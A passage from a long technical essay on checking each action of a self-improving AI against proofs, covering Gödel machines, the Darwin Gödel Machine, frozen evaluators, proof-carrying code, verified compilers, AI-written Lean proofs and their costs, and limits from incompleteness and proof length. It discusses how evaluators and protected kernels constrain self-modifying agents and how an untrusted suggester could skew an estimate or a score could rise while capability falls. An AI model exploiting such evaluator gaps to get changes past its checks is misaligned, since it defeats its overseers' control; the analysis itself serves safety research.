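However, nobody has such an estimator. Christiano and colleagues know of none that meets even their basic requirements, and they call their discussion of consistency speculative. Using an estimator to assess arguments from an untrusted suggester would also be risky, because the suggester could skew the estimate by withholding information, as in the coin toss example. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them, even if every argument has to be valid. A builder that switches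 from proofs to estimates therefore loses the advantage of being able to accept a proof from anyone.

### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that is given axioms about its hardware, initial code, environment and rewards. It can rewrite any part of its code, even the part that searches for proofs, if it first proves that the rewrite is better than continuing the search. A rewrite that passes this test is therefore also better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. The machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who thought that without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

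Programmers routinely improve software without proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool sounds useful, but its effect depends on how the underlying language model was trained, so it may help one setup and hinder another. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, so their system tests each change on coding tasks.

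The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model stays fixed and only the code changes. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
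3. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and a version that kept only the latest agent, and both did worse. The gains also carried over to another model and another benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved code 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

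A child can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, and the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops. A Gödel machine could have accepted those drops only if it could prove that they would lead to better agents later. The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate bad children because they run in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, and their ancestors remain in the archive. A builder that has already sent a factory the design of an independent computer has no such protection.

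The agents cannot edit the code that picks parents and maintains the archive. In the reply to Christiano, Fallenstein had suggested that a small protected layer like this, which only humans could modify, would probably be enough for self-improving tools that help programmers on the way to human-level AI. Fallenstein thought it much less suitable for an AI acting in the world, because it would tie the AI to a single architecture.

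### Frozen evaluators

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a fixed core, called the kernel, that tests edits to the rest of the system. The kernel first checks that an edit changes at most 12 files, all of them permitted ones, and leaves the kernel's own files byte-for-byte identical. It then scores the edited agent on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. It accepts the edit if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. Edits with gains above 0.3 go to a human reviewer, presumably because such a large gain may mean the test is flawed.

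The 0.03 allowance is for noise, but it can add up. If the kernel compares each edit with the version then in use, ten edits could lower a score by 0.3 in total without any failing.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the criticism that current systems keep their procedure for improving themselves fixed, which makes them rigid where they most need flexibility. This rigidity is a safeguard for a builder that has to trust its evaluator, but it also limits progress. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled because all the candidates eventually looked about equally good.

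The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) freezes its evaluators only between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, rival evaluators judge a fixed set of examples with known answers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if the results make it fairly certain that the challenger is better, and the system then deletes the old evaluator's scores. In one experiment, agents wrote research papers for a panel of four AI reviewers. The panel accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers from the best writer the system found, against 21.8 per cent for a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator. The gains in writing mathematical proofs were smaller, and a hand-built system still produced more proofs that earned full marks.

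The examples with known answers work here like T's axioms in a proof checker. The agents can't change them, and every later judgement depends on them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits the evaluators to what the examples can measure.

A test may also measure the wrong ability. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving its own code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that an agent's own score can diverge from its descendants' performance. It cites an experiment that compared an agent discovered by AI with one built by people as improvers, with three runs each from the same starting point. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, which the experimenters called inconclusive. The Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses the possible divergence by ranking agents on how well their descendants do.

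### What a score can establish

Even an evaluator that measures its score perfectly can approve a series of harmful changes. Moser and colleagues prove this by constructing such a series. In a version with ten tasks and a time limit, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes the program fast on one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. Nobody has tried to cheat the test. Retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and requiring a proof that each new program can solve everything its predecessor could would have blocked the first update.

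Statistics can deal with some of the risk that builds up over many updates. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof for each rewrite with a statistical certificate. It divides a fixed error budget among the updates, which limits the chance of ever accepting one that is not an improvement. A budget of 5 per cent, for example, could allow 2.5 per cent for the first update, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. Each update must then be confirmed with more certainty than the last, but the number of test runs needed to confirm a given gain in an average score grows only with the logarithm of the required certainty.

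But an average can rise even if one run in a million ends in disaster, and detecting such a rare failure takes millions of runs. The certificate also covers only the objective that the designers specified. It can't provide the confidence Fallenstein wanted about situations that nobody can test.

A proof can cover every input and time step, including situations nobody has tested, but only for the system and environment that its axioms describe. A benchmark runs the actual agent, so it can show that a new tool causes the language model to make mistakes, even if nobody knows why and no axiom describes the model's behaviour. *Infinity Machine* combines an exact check with tests. The kernel confirms without statistics that its own files haven't changed, and it uses test scores for edits whose effects nobody can prove. Fallenstein's database example divides the work in a similar way, but the exact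 check in *Infinity Machine* covers only whether the kernel's files are the same, not whether the kernel's judgements are right.

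## What it costs to attach and check a proof at every step

Even when a proof exists, a system that checks every action needs time and resources, because someone has to find the proof, store it or send it to the checker, and run the checker before the action is due. Engineers have built systems like this since the 1990s. In most of them, finding a proof takes far more work than checking it, though satisfiability solvers are an exception.

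### Proof-carrying code

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the machine, and a faulty program inside it can damage everything else. Applications sometimes want to run their own code there because it is faster. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, gave the kernel a way to accept such code from a supplier it has no reason to trust. They called the method proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

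1. The kernel publishes a safety policy. This contains a set of axioms, a procedure that turns any program into a statement that the program is safe, and a list of what the kernel promises about the machine when it calls the program.
2. The supplier runs the procedure on its own program and proves the resulting statement.
3. The supplier sends the machine code together with the proof.
4. The kernel runs the procedure on the code it received and checks that the proof proves that statement.
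5. If the proof passes, the kernel runs the code without any further checks.

The kernel itself works out the statement to be proved in step 4, so a supplier can't attach a proof about one program to a different one. Tampering goes unnoticed only if the altered code still satisfies the policy.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table whose entries each hold a tag and a data word. A supplier's program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The example program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word if the tag is not zero. The procedure works backwards through these instructions and produces a statement that both words are readable and that the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. The kernel already guarantees this, so the proof needs little more than the fact that adding 8 to an address and then subtracting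 8 gives the original address. The kernel checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

Their main experiment used four packet filters, which are small programs that examine each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. The three costs were:

- Finding: 5 to 10 seconds per proof, using a theorem prover that Necula and Lee called a toy. When it got stuck, a programmer had to teach it a new fact about arithmetic.
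- Sending: 385 to 1,024 bytes for the whole package, with the proof about three times as large as the code.
- Checking: 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds on a 175-megahertz processor, with a checker about five pages long.

Finding a proof took at least 2,000 times as long as checking it. The supplier does the slower work, which suits a receiver that has to deal with many suppliers.

The kernel also checks the proof only once for each filter. The usual alternative at the time was an interpreter that tested every memory access as the filter ran, and it was about ten times slower. For one filter, the time saved over the interpreter made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets. Compared with another alternative, which inserted tests into the machine code, this took 28,000 packets. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so both periods were under half a minute.

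A single proof covers everything the filter will ever do, and a builder would like to have such a proof for its successor. Löb's theorem does not prevent this for the filter, because the filter does not act on proofs of its own.

The lecture notes *CSE 227* say that proofs in the original prototype could grow exponentially with program size, and that later research worked on shrinking them. Branches can cause this growth because the safety statement for the point before a branch includes the statements for both paths. If the paths rejoin, the statement for the rest of the program appears twice. Written out in full, twenty such branches in a row would produce about a million copies. For a loop, which the filters did not have, the supplier also has to provide an invariant, a fact that remains true each time the loop repeats.

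Necula and Lee point out that a supplier who can't find a proof can make the proof easier by adding a run-time test to the program, though the test slows the program down. An agent could do the same with its actions. It may be impossible to prove that an account will have enough money on Friday, but it is easy to prove that "on Friday, pay the bill if the account has enough money" won't overdraw the account.

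### Proving a compiler correct or checking its output

A compiler translates the code people write into machine code, and an error in the compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. The two ways to guard against this closely resemble general approval and per-action checking.

CompCert, a compiler for the C language developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, takes the first way. It comes with a proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq), that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. Like Edinburgh LCF, Rocq has a small trusted core, or kernel. The second way is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in 1998. Each time the compiler runs, a separate program checks that the output matches the input, and nobody proves anything about the compiler itself.

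Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The correctness proof made up 76 per cent of those lines and the compiler's algorithms 14 per cent, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Once the proof is finished, using the compiler requires no further proof work.

Suppose that proving the compiler correct costs V, building a validator costs B, and validating one translation costs v. After N translations, the proof is the cheaper choice if

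V < B + Nv.

Each new version of a compiler needs at least part of its proof redone, while a validator that checks only the input and output can often stay as it is. If the compiler never changed, heavy use would always justify the proof eventually. However, a validator may fail to validate a correct translation, and someone then has to investigate or recompile the program with fewer optimisations.

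So proving the compiler correct takes less work when the compiler is stable and runs constantly, while validating its output takes less work when the compiler changes often or uses methods that are hard to reason about. A self-improving system is an extreme case of the second kind, because it may replace its proof-finding methods every week, and its builder will understand the newest ones least. Harrison's point about checking output instead of programs applies even more strongly to such a system.

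CompCert uses both approaches. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler must decide which values to keep in them. Finding a good arrangement is difficult, but it's easy to check that no two values needed at the same time share a register. CompCert leaves the search to an unproved program and checks each result with a small validator that Leroy's group proved correct. A self-improving system could divide its work in the same way, using general proofs for the simple parts that rarely change and checking each result from the rest.

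### Certificates from satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and determines whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. If one does, the solver can give that assignment, and a checker only has to substitute it into the formula. If none does, the solver has to prove that every assignment fails, and that proof can be enormous.

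In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to prove that any division of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves at least one group containing a Pythagorean triple, which is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate, from which anyone can rebuild the proof by redoing much of the computation. Heule's later proof about a colouring problem known as Schur number five was about two petabytes long, ten times the size of the first, and a formally verified checker accepted it.

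Checking these certificates saves much less work than checking a packet filter's proof. The standard format lists the new constraints that the solver derived, but doesn't record how each one follows from those before it. The checker has to work that out, which repeats some of the solver's reasoning, so checking often takes about as long as solving. The rules of the 2020 SAT Competition allowed a solver 5,000 seconds for each problem and a checker up to 40,000 seconds for the certificate. Newer formats include hints about where each constraint comes from, which make checking faster but the files longer.

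Even a short checking program can take a very long time to run if the proof is long. A checker that reviews proposals from a powerful suggester therefore needs a limit on proof size, or a single proposal could occupy it for days. The agent would take its fallback action whenever a proof exceeded the limit.

### What AI has changed

Until recently, people had to write most proofs about software by hand. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that about 8,700 lines of C had needed about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code, and about 20 person-years of work. Verified software is still rare, which *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes more to the labor of writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory.

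AI systems can now do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested language models on writing programs together with proofs that the programs meet given specifications. The models succeeded on 82.2 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in most of the proof, but on only 26.8 per cent in the proof assistant Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. Eight months later, in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a search tool for Lean's mathematics library and up to 50 calls per task. The model solved 95.0 per cent of 423 Lean tasks from the benchmark. Some of the gain came from the tools and extra attempts, but a per-action system could use those too.

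Complete software projects are harder than single tasks. *Vero* (2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for whole repositories, each with many specifications. The costs were:

| Model | Cost per finished repository | Cost per proved specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | $106 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $248 | $1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $317 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | $464 | $0.53 |

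These figures divide total spending by the number of successes, so they include the cost of failed attempts. Some of the spending is estimated because 223 runs reached the time limit before reporting their usage. The cheaper settings proved many easy specifications but rarely finished a repository. A checker that requires a complete proof would reject an unfinished repository, so the expensive setting is better value when the proposed action is to install a whole program. Failed runs also cost more than successful ones, because the agents spent the rest of their budget on specifications they never proved. A time limit would save some of that money.

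*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verifying cryptographic software costs a few dollars per line of Rust code. AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, or roughly 25 lines per theorem. The longest proof had about 1,100 lines, and only 14 had more than 500. The agents wrote longer proofs than people do, but that matters little if only a checker has to process them.

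In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel, at the machine-code level. This cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rent for several cloud machines. The surviving records cover 2,153 hours of agent time, a substantial part of which the agents spent waiting for Rocq, the proof checker. An agent usually tests many drafts before one passes, so a slow checker also makes finding a proof slower and more expensive. People sent the agents 6,058 prompts. Half of these had 13 words or fewer, but the long ones settled design questions.

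Better organisation is lowering the cost of writing proofs further. *Harnessing Code Agents* argues that a general coding agent can write whole Rocq proofs without specialised machinery. *RAIN* (2026) finds that a small agent specialised for Rocq succeeds about as often as general ones but costs 48.8 per cent less than Claude Code and 17.3 per cent less than Codex. For Lean, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports that a system whose scheduler divides the work among four specialised agents costs up to 30.9 per cent less than its strongest rival on problems that both could solve.

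Formal proofs have also become common in AI-written mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and in some cases it covers only an intermediate result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent and very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000.

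Writing a proof out formally can now take less work than finding it. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* relays OpenAI's figures for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. Individuals can afford smaller projects. A project on a theorem in plasma physics produced 10,445 lines of Lean in ten days for about $6,300, or 60 cents a line, according to its page on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software.

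The largest Lean proof so far is at the other extreme on all three measures. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write). The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main mathematics library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's own figures for building the proof from scratch: 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 gibibytes of memory.

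The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the proof on his own machine. He succeeded on a larger one that Anthropic lent him, and he confirms in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof passes. Writing the proof took about 45 times as much elapsed time as building it, a far smaller ratio than for the packet filters. This is partly because Lean code is a set of instructions for constructing a proof, so a build has to follow them before the kernel can check the result.

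Maintaining such a proof can also take a lot of work. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. When Anthropic moved to a newer version of Lean and its library, 26 per cent of the files changed and 19 per cent needed individual repairs. A system with a fixed checker avoids most of this work because it can discard each proof once it has acted. It would have to maintain only the general theorems it reuses.

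### Acting in real time

A moving machine can't wait a minute for a proof, as a software agent often can. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial in which a simulated car used model checking to plan how to overtake on a busy road. Model checking explores every state of a finite model instead of testing a supplied proof. Verifying the model took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling it from the latest sensor data took about 3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres.

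Chandler and colleagues removed most of the delay by fixing the structure of the model in advance. They wrote a small model checker for a wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a cheap on-board computer. The model's 15 states are places the robot could reach by turning or driving straight on, and each new scan only updates which of them are free of obstacles. In two tests, updating the model and finding a safe path took 9.22 and 10.87 milliseconds, well within the 200 milliseconds between scans. The car in the example would travel about 22 centimetres in 11 milliseconds.

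The robot's world was much simpler than a road. Only the robot moved, and the scanner recorded obstacles as points on a flat plane. Adding detail to the model adds states, and there can quickly be too many to explore in time.

An agent that uses proofs could prepare in the same way, by proving in advance that a type of action is safe whenever certain conditions hold. It would then only have to verify that the latest observation meets those conditions.

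A moving machine also needs a different kind of fallback action. Doing nothing may be harmless for an agent that edits files, but a car would keep moving. Its fallback might be to brake, and it has to start while there is still room to stop. Even a valid proof is useless if it arrives after that point.

### A budget for one agent

In *Vero*, GPT-5.5 proved 65 per cent of the specifications at medium effort and 87 per cent at extra-high effort. This cost about 34 cents per specification attempted at medium effort and $1.06 at extra-high effort. If an agent made 1,000 proposals a day, such as changes to a company's software, and each was about as hard to prove acceptable as an average specification in *Vero*, attempting the proofs would cost about $340 a day at medium effort and $1,060 at extra-high effort.

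For the length of the proofs, take the average of 25 lines from the cryptographic software. For checking, the build of Fermat's Last Theorem gives a rough rate of six lines per second for each processor core, assuming that all 96 cores were busy. The agent's daily budget is then roughly:

| | Medium effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that pass | 650 | 870 |
| Fallback actions | 350 | 130 |
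| Cost of finding proofs | $340 | $1,060 |
| Proof to store or send | 16,000 lines | 22,000 lines |
| Time to check on one core | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |

Finding the proofs takes nearly all of the work. Even if the agent kept every proof for a year at the higher effort, the proofs would total about 8 million lines, fewer than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each check takes about four seconds, and one core could do a day's checks in an hour.

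The higher effort gets 220 more proposals through for an extra $720, or a little over $3 each. It is worth paying for if the average value of those additional actions to the company is higher than that. The higher effort costs about $390,000 a year, which would be modest for an agent that manages a bank's payment software but far too much for one that tidies up files.

The cost falls sharply if most actions are routine. Suppose general theorems proved in advance cover 95 per cent of the proposals, so the agent only has to confirm that the theorems' conditions hold. The other 50 proposals would cost about $53 a day at the higher effort. These figures exclude the cost of writing the specifications, which *Vero* supplied to its agents, and assume that the agent's proposals are no harder than the benchmark's.

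A robot that makes a decision every 200 milliseconds makes 432,000 a day. At $1.06 each, new proofs for all of them would cost about $458,000 a day, and most would arrive too late. If the robot could use proofs as short as those for the packet filters, checking them at 2.4 milliseconds each would take only about 17 minutes a day. But finding them at 5 seconds each would require 25 computers running continuously, and each proof would still arrive 25 decisions late. The practical course is to prove the robot's control program safe once, as Necula and Lee did with their filters, and to require a new proof only when someone proposes to replace the program.

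## Which actions are lost for want of a proof

At the success rates in *Vero*, an agent that makes 1,000 proposals a day has to use its fallback in place of 130 to 350 of them. Some of those proposals are bad, and others have a proof that would have been found with a bigger budget. But a good action can lack a usable proof at any budget. T may be unable to prove that it is acceptable, the shortest T-proof may be too long to write down, or its effects may depend on things nobody has described in a formal language.

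### True statements that T cannot prove

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove Goodstein's theorem for each starting number but not for all of them at once. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore have a proof for each action of some type but no proof for the policy of taking such actions.

To build a Goodstein sequence, write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps climbing for a very long time. It reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

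The proof that every sequence ends uses ordinals. At each step, it replaces the current base with the infinite ordinal ω, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore keep decreasing, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals has to end. This argument works in PA for the ordinals below any one tower of ωs, which is enough for any given starting number, but no single PA-proof covers all the towers.

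Suppose T is PA and the specification requires every job that the agent starts to finish eventually. A job that follows the sequence from 4 passes. A service that starts such a job for whatever number a customer sends does not pass, because its proof would have to cover every starting number. An agent that stays behind its checker loses little by this, since it can wait for the customer's number and prove that one job will finish. The loss falls on a machine like the factory's computer, whose builder needs the general statement. (PA can prove that it has a proof for each starting number, and Weaver's box rule would let a machine act on that.)

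If T is ZFC, the service passes too, because ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem. If ZFC is consistent, there are truths it can't prove, including its own consistency, but they seldom turn up in ordinary work. Even for PA, the first widely accepted example of such a truth from ordinary mathematics came in 1977, 46 years after Gödel published his incompleteness theorems.

The example is also a little artificial, because a sensible specification would set a deadline. A finite calculation can settle whether a given program finishes within a given number of steps, and writing out that calculation always gives a proof in T of the true answer. The agent's problem is then the length of the proof.

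### Proofs that are too long to write

Weaver describes a machine that can easily prove □A but can't write out a proof of A, because that proof is astronomically long. The machine may even have a program that provably writes out the proof, but it could never finish running it. Since the machine may act only after proving A, it can't act. Weaver calls this the problem of reflective trust because the machine fails to trust its own future work.

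The statement "no T-proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols" is a good example. For any particular n it is a claim about finitely many texts, so T can prove it if T is consistent. The obvious proof checks the texts one at a time, so its length grows exponentially with n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, recounts how logicians worked out how much shorter a proof can be. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that the length must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, and asked whether a polynomial length was enough, which it turned out to be. Pudlák's own construction relies on the fact that T can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for its whole language, and a proof of n symbols cannot contain anything more complex. Later work raised the lower bound to about n/(log n)² for proof systems with a convenient rule for naming objects.

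If we add the axiom "T is consistent", the statement for any n has a proof only slightly longer than n written in digits, so the proof's length grows as log n. For n equal to a trillion, the proof takes 40 binary digits and a few lines around them. In T alone, the lower bound is roughly 630 million symbols, up to a constant factor. For n = 10³⁰, it is about 10²⁶ symbols, too many for anyone to store.

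This is also a real instance of reflective trust. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can produce the polynomial-length proofs efficiently, and even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the program always works. So for n = 10³⁰, an agent can have the program and a short proof that the full proof exists, without having the full proof.

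For moderate n, the same proofs give a builder a limited way around Löb's theorem. T can't prove that all T-proofs are free of contradictions, but it can prove this for texts of up to n symbols, and a successor whose checker refuses longer texts will never act on a longer text. For claims like "the valve never opens", consistency up to a suitable length is enough, although that length grows with the period the builder wants to cover. This requires one proof that is nearly as long as the longest text it applies to, or longer.

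The proofs probably have to be much longer if the successor reasons in a stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about T plus "T is consistent". He thinks conjectures of this kind must be extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains what such a result would mean for someone who accepts only a weak theory and wonders whether to search PA for a contradiction. Any proof they could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it might not persuade them to stop looking. A builder would be in the same position with its stronger successor.

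If the successor's theory is only slightly stronger than the checker's, the proofs may still be short enough to use. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic (PA) has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened consistency statement that PA still cannot prove.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger theory can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function allows for. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a simple argument for the case where the stronger theory is T plus one new axiom A that T can't prove:

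1. Suppose some computable function f limits the saving, so that any theorem of T with a proof of n symbols in the stronger theory has a T-proof of at most f(n) symbols.
2. For every sentence B, the stronger theory has a short proof of "A or B", because A is an axiom. The length of this proof depends only on the length of B.
3. T proves "A or B" exactly when T plus "not A" proves B.
4. So anyone who wanted to know whether T plus "not A" proves B could search the T-proofs of "A or B" up to the length that f allows, and then stop.
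5. But T plus "not A" is a consistent theory that contains arithmetic, and no algorithm can tell which sentences such a theory proves. So f does not exist.

The speed-up theorem shows that restating a suggester's argument in T can make it much longer. A successor that reasons in T plus A may have a one-page argument for an action whose shortest proof in T would not fit in any computer, and the old checker will reject that action.

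How often this would happen is less clear. The theorem guarantees only that such cases exist, and the ones in the argument are sentences like "A or B", which nobody would need to prove before acting.

### Claims about the physical world

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, quote the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that programming is an exact science, because the consequences of running a program follow from its text by deduction. They point out that this is not entirely true, since programs run on hardware and their full consequences depend on physics, which is inexact. They still follow Hoare in separating the question of whether the machine carries out its instructions from the question of what would happen if it did.

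Given the usual formula, T can prove that a car braking from 20 metres per second stops within 34 metres if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.6, and that it needs about 204 metres on ice, where the coefficient is 0.1. But T cannot prove which road the car is on. If the agent needs an unconditional proof that the car will stop in time, it can never drive. The designers could let it drive by adding "the coefficient is at least 0.6" as an axiom, but on an icy day the agent would then have valid proofs that the car will stop in time, even for actions that lead to a crash.

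Friction has a formula, but for many useful actions nobody can write down even the conditional statement to be proved. This was true of the new tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine gave its coding agents, because the tools' value depended on how a language model would respond to them. It is also true of most decisions that depend on what a patient, a customer or a rival will do next. A stronger theory or a faster computer will not give the suggester a statement to prove in these cases.

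### Choosing actions that are easy to prove

Steinhardt replied, in the 2013 debate with Fallenstein and others, that an agent can choose what it proposes. Program analysers already work that way. An analyser takes a program and a property, such as never using memory before reserving it, and either proves that the program has the property, gives a counterexample, or returns "unsure". Since no algorithm can decide these questions for every program, the analyser looks for conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for the property. It fails to prove the property for some programs that have it, but its positive answers are always right. An AI whose analyser returns "unsure" about a change to its own code can try a different change.

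Microsoft's .NET platform has a verifier that shows how little can be lost by requiring a proof. After each instruction in a program, it records what types of data could be on top of the stack (the program's working memory). If one path leaves a number there and another leaves a piece of text, and the next instruction adds 1, the verifier rejects the program, even if the second path can never run. Compilers for languages such as C# still normally produce code that passes, unless a programmer has marked part of it as unsafe. Programmers rarely notice the good programs that the verifier rejects, because a similar one that passes is nearly always available.

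One participant who had written a verifier like this thought it was weaker evidence than Steinhardt supposed. A person had come up with the idea of tracking types through the program, and the verifier only filled in the details. An AI limited to the proof strategies its programmers had packaged for it would have huge gaps in what it could do. If it invented its own strategies, it would be a far more general reasoner, and Löb's theorem would apply if it tried to vouch for its own proofs.

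I would be a mistake, though, to count this against per-action checking.

The stronger reply to Steinhardt is that if a successor's advantage lies in methods that T can't justify, restricting it to actions with T-proofs removes that advantage, and choosing a different action doesn't restore it. A successor that is better than its builder at judging people or training neural networks may have no similar action with a T-proof.

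Nobody seems to have counted how often a useful change is hard or impossible to prove useful, but some evidence is relevant. In *Vero*, more effort cut GPT-5.5's failures by well over half, so most failures at the lower setting came from too little effort rather than a lack of proofs. Those specifications were already in formal language, however. Zhang and colleagues, who worked on changes to AI agents themselves, considered it impossible in practice to prove most such changes beneficial. This evidence suggests that an agent loses very few useful actions because T cannot prove a statement, more because proofs are long, and by far the most because nobody can formalize the claim.

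### Adding axioms or asking for less

The designers can choose to add axioms to T. If they add the axioms "if PA proves φ, then φ" to PA, the agent can prove Goodstein's theorem and install the service. If they add "T is consistent", the proof of 630 million symbols shrinks to a few lines.

The agent can't decide to add an axiom itself, because it would need a T-proof of the axiom, so it has to wait for people. They could get any addition wrong, and a single false axiom can invalidate every later guarantee. The need for new axioms also doesn't go away. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) mentions a result by Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman, who showed that repeatedly adding soundness axioms, through infinitely many levels, eventually proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Fallenstein and Kumar warn that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the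 levels can be described in many ways, and picking a description that leads to a given truth can be as hard as discovering the truth.

A reviewer assessing MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, thought that a finite supply of such axioms might be enough, since it would let agents build successors to any depth the designers choose. The reviewer also suggested a modular design, in which an agent may improve certain components as long as they keep some relatively weak properties. Nate Soares of MIRI answered both points in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He wrote that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. Finite supplies helped "in a sense", but MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning. It was not planning to run such agents, and it was not held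 back by the lack of a big enough number. This is a fair account of MIRI's aims, but it doesn't rule out using a finite supply in practice.

Requiring the agent to prove less, as the reviewer's modular design does, often works for ordinary software. An agent that can't prove a job will finish can add a timer that stops it after an hour. The agent can then act, but the proof no longer covers what the customer wanted, because the timer might stop the job a minute before it would have finished.

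### Admitting a faster checker

When a proof exists but is too long, the designers can keep T as it is and change the checker. Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa does this. It starts from a checker simple enough for people to verify by reading it, according to its project page, *Milawa*. That checker verifies a more powerful one, which verifies the next, and so on.

The first checker takes up about 800 lines of code and accepts only proofs that spell out every primitive step. Replacing it works as follows:

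1. The user writes a new checker as a function in Milawa's logic.
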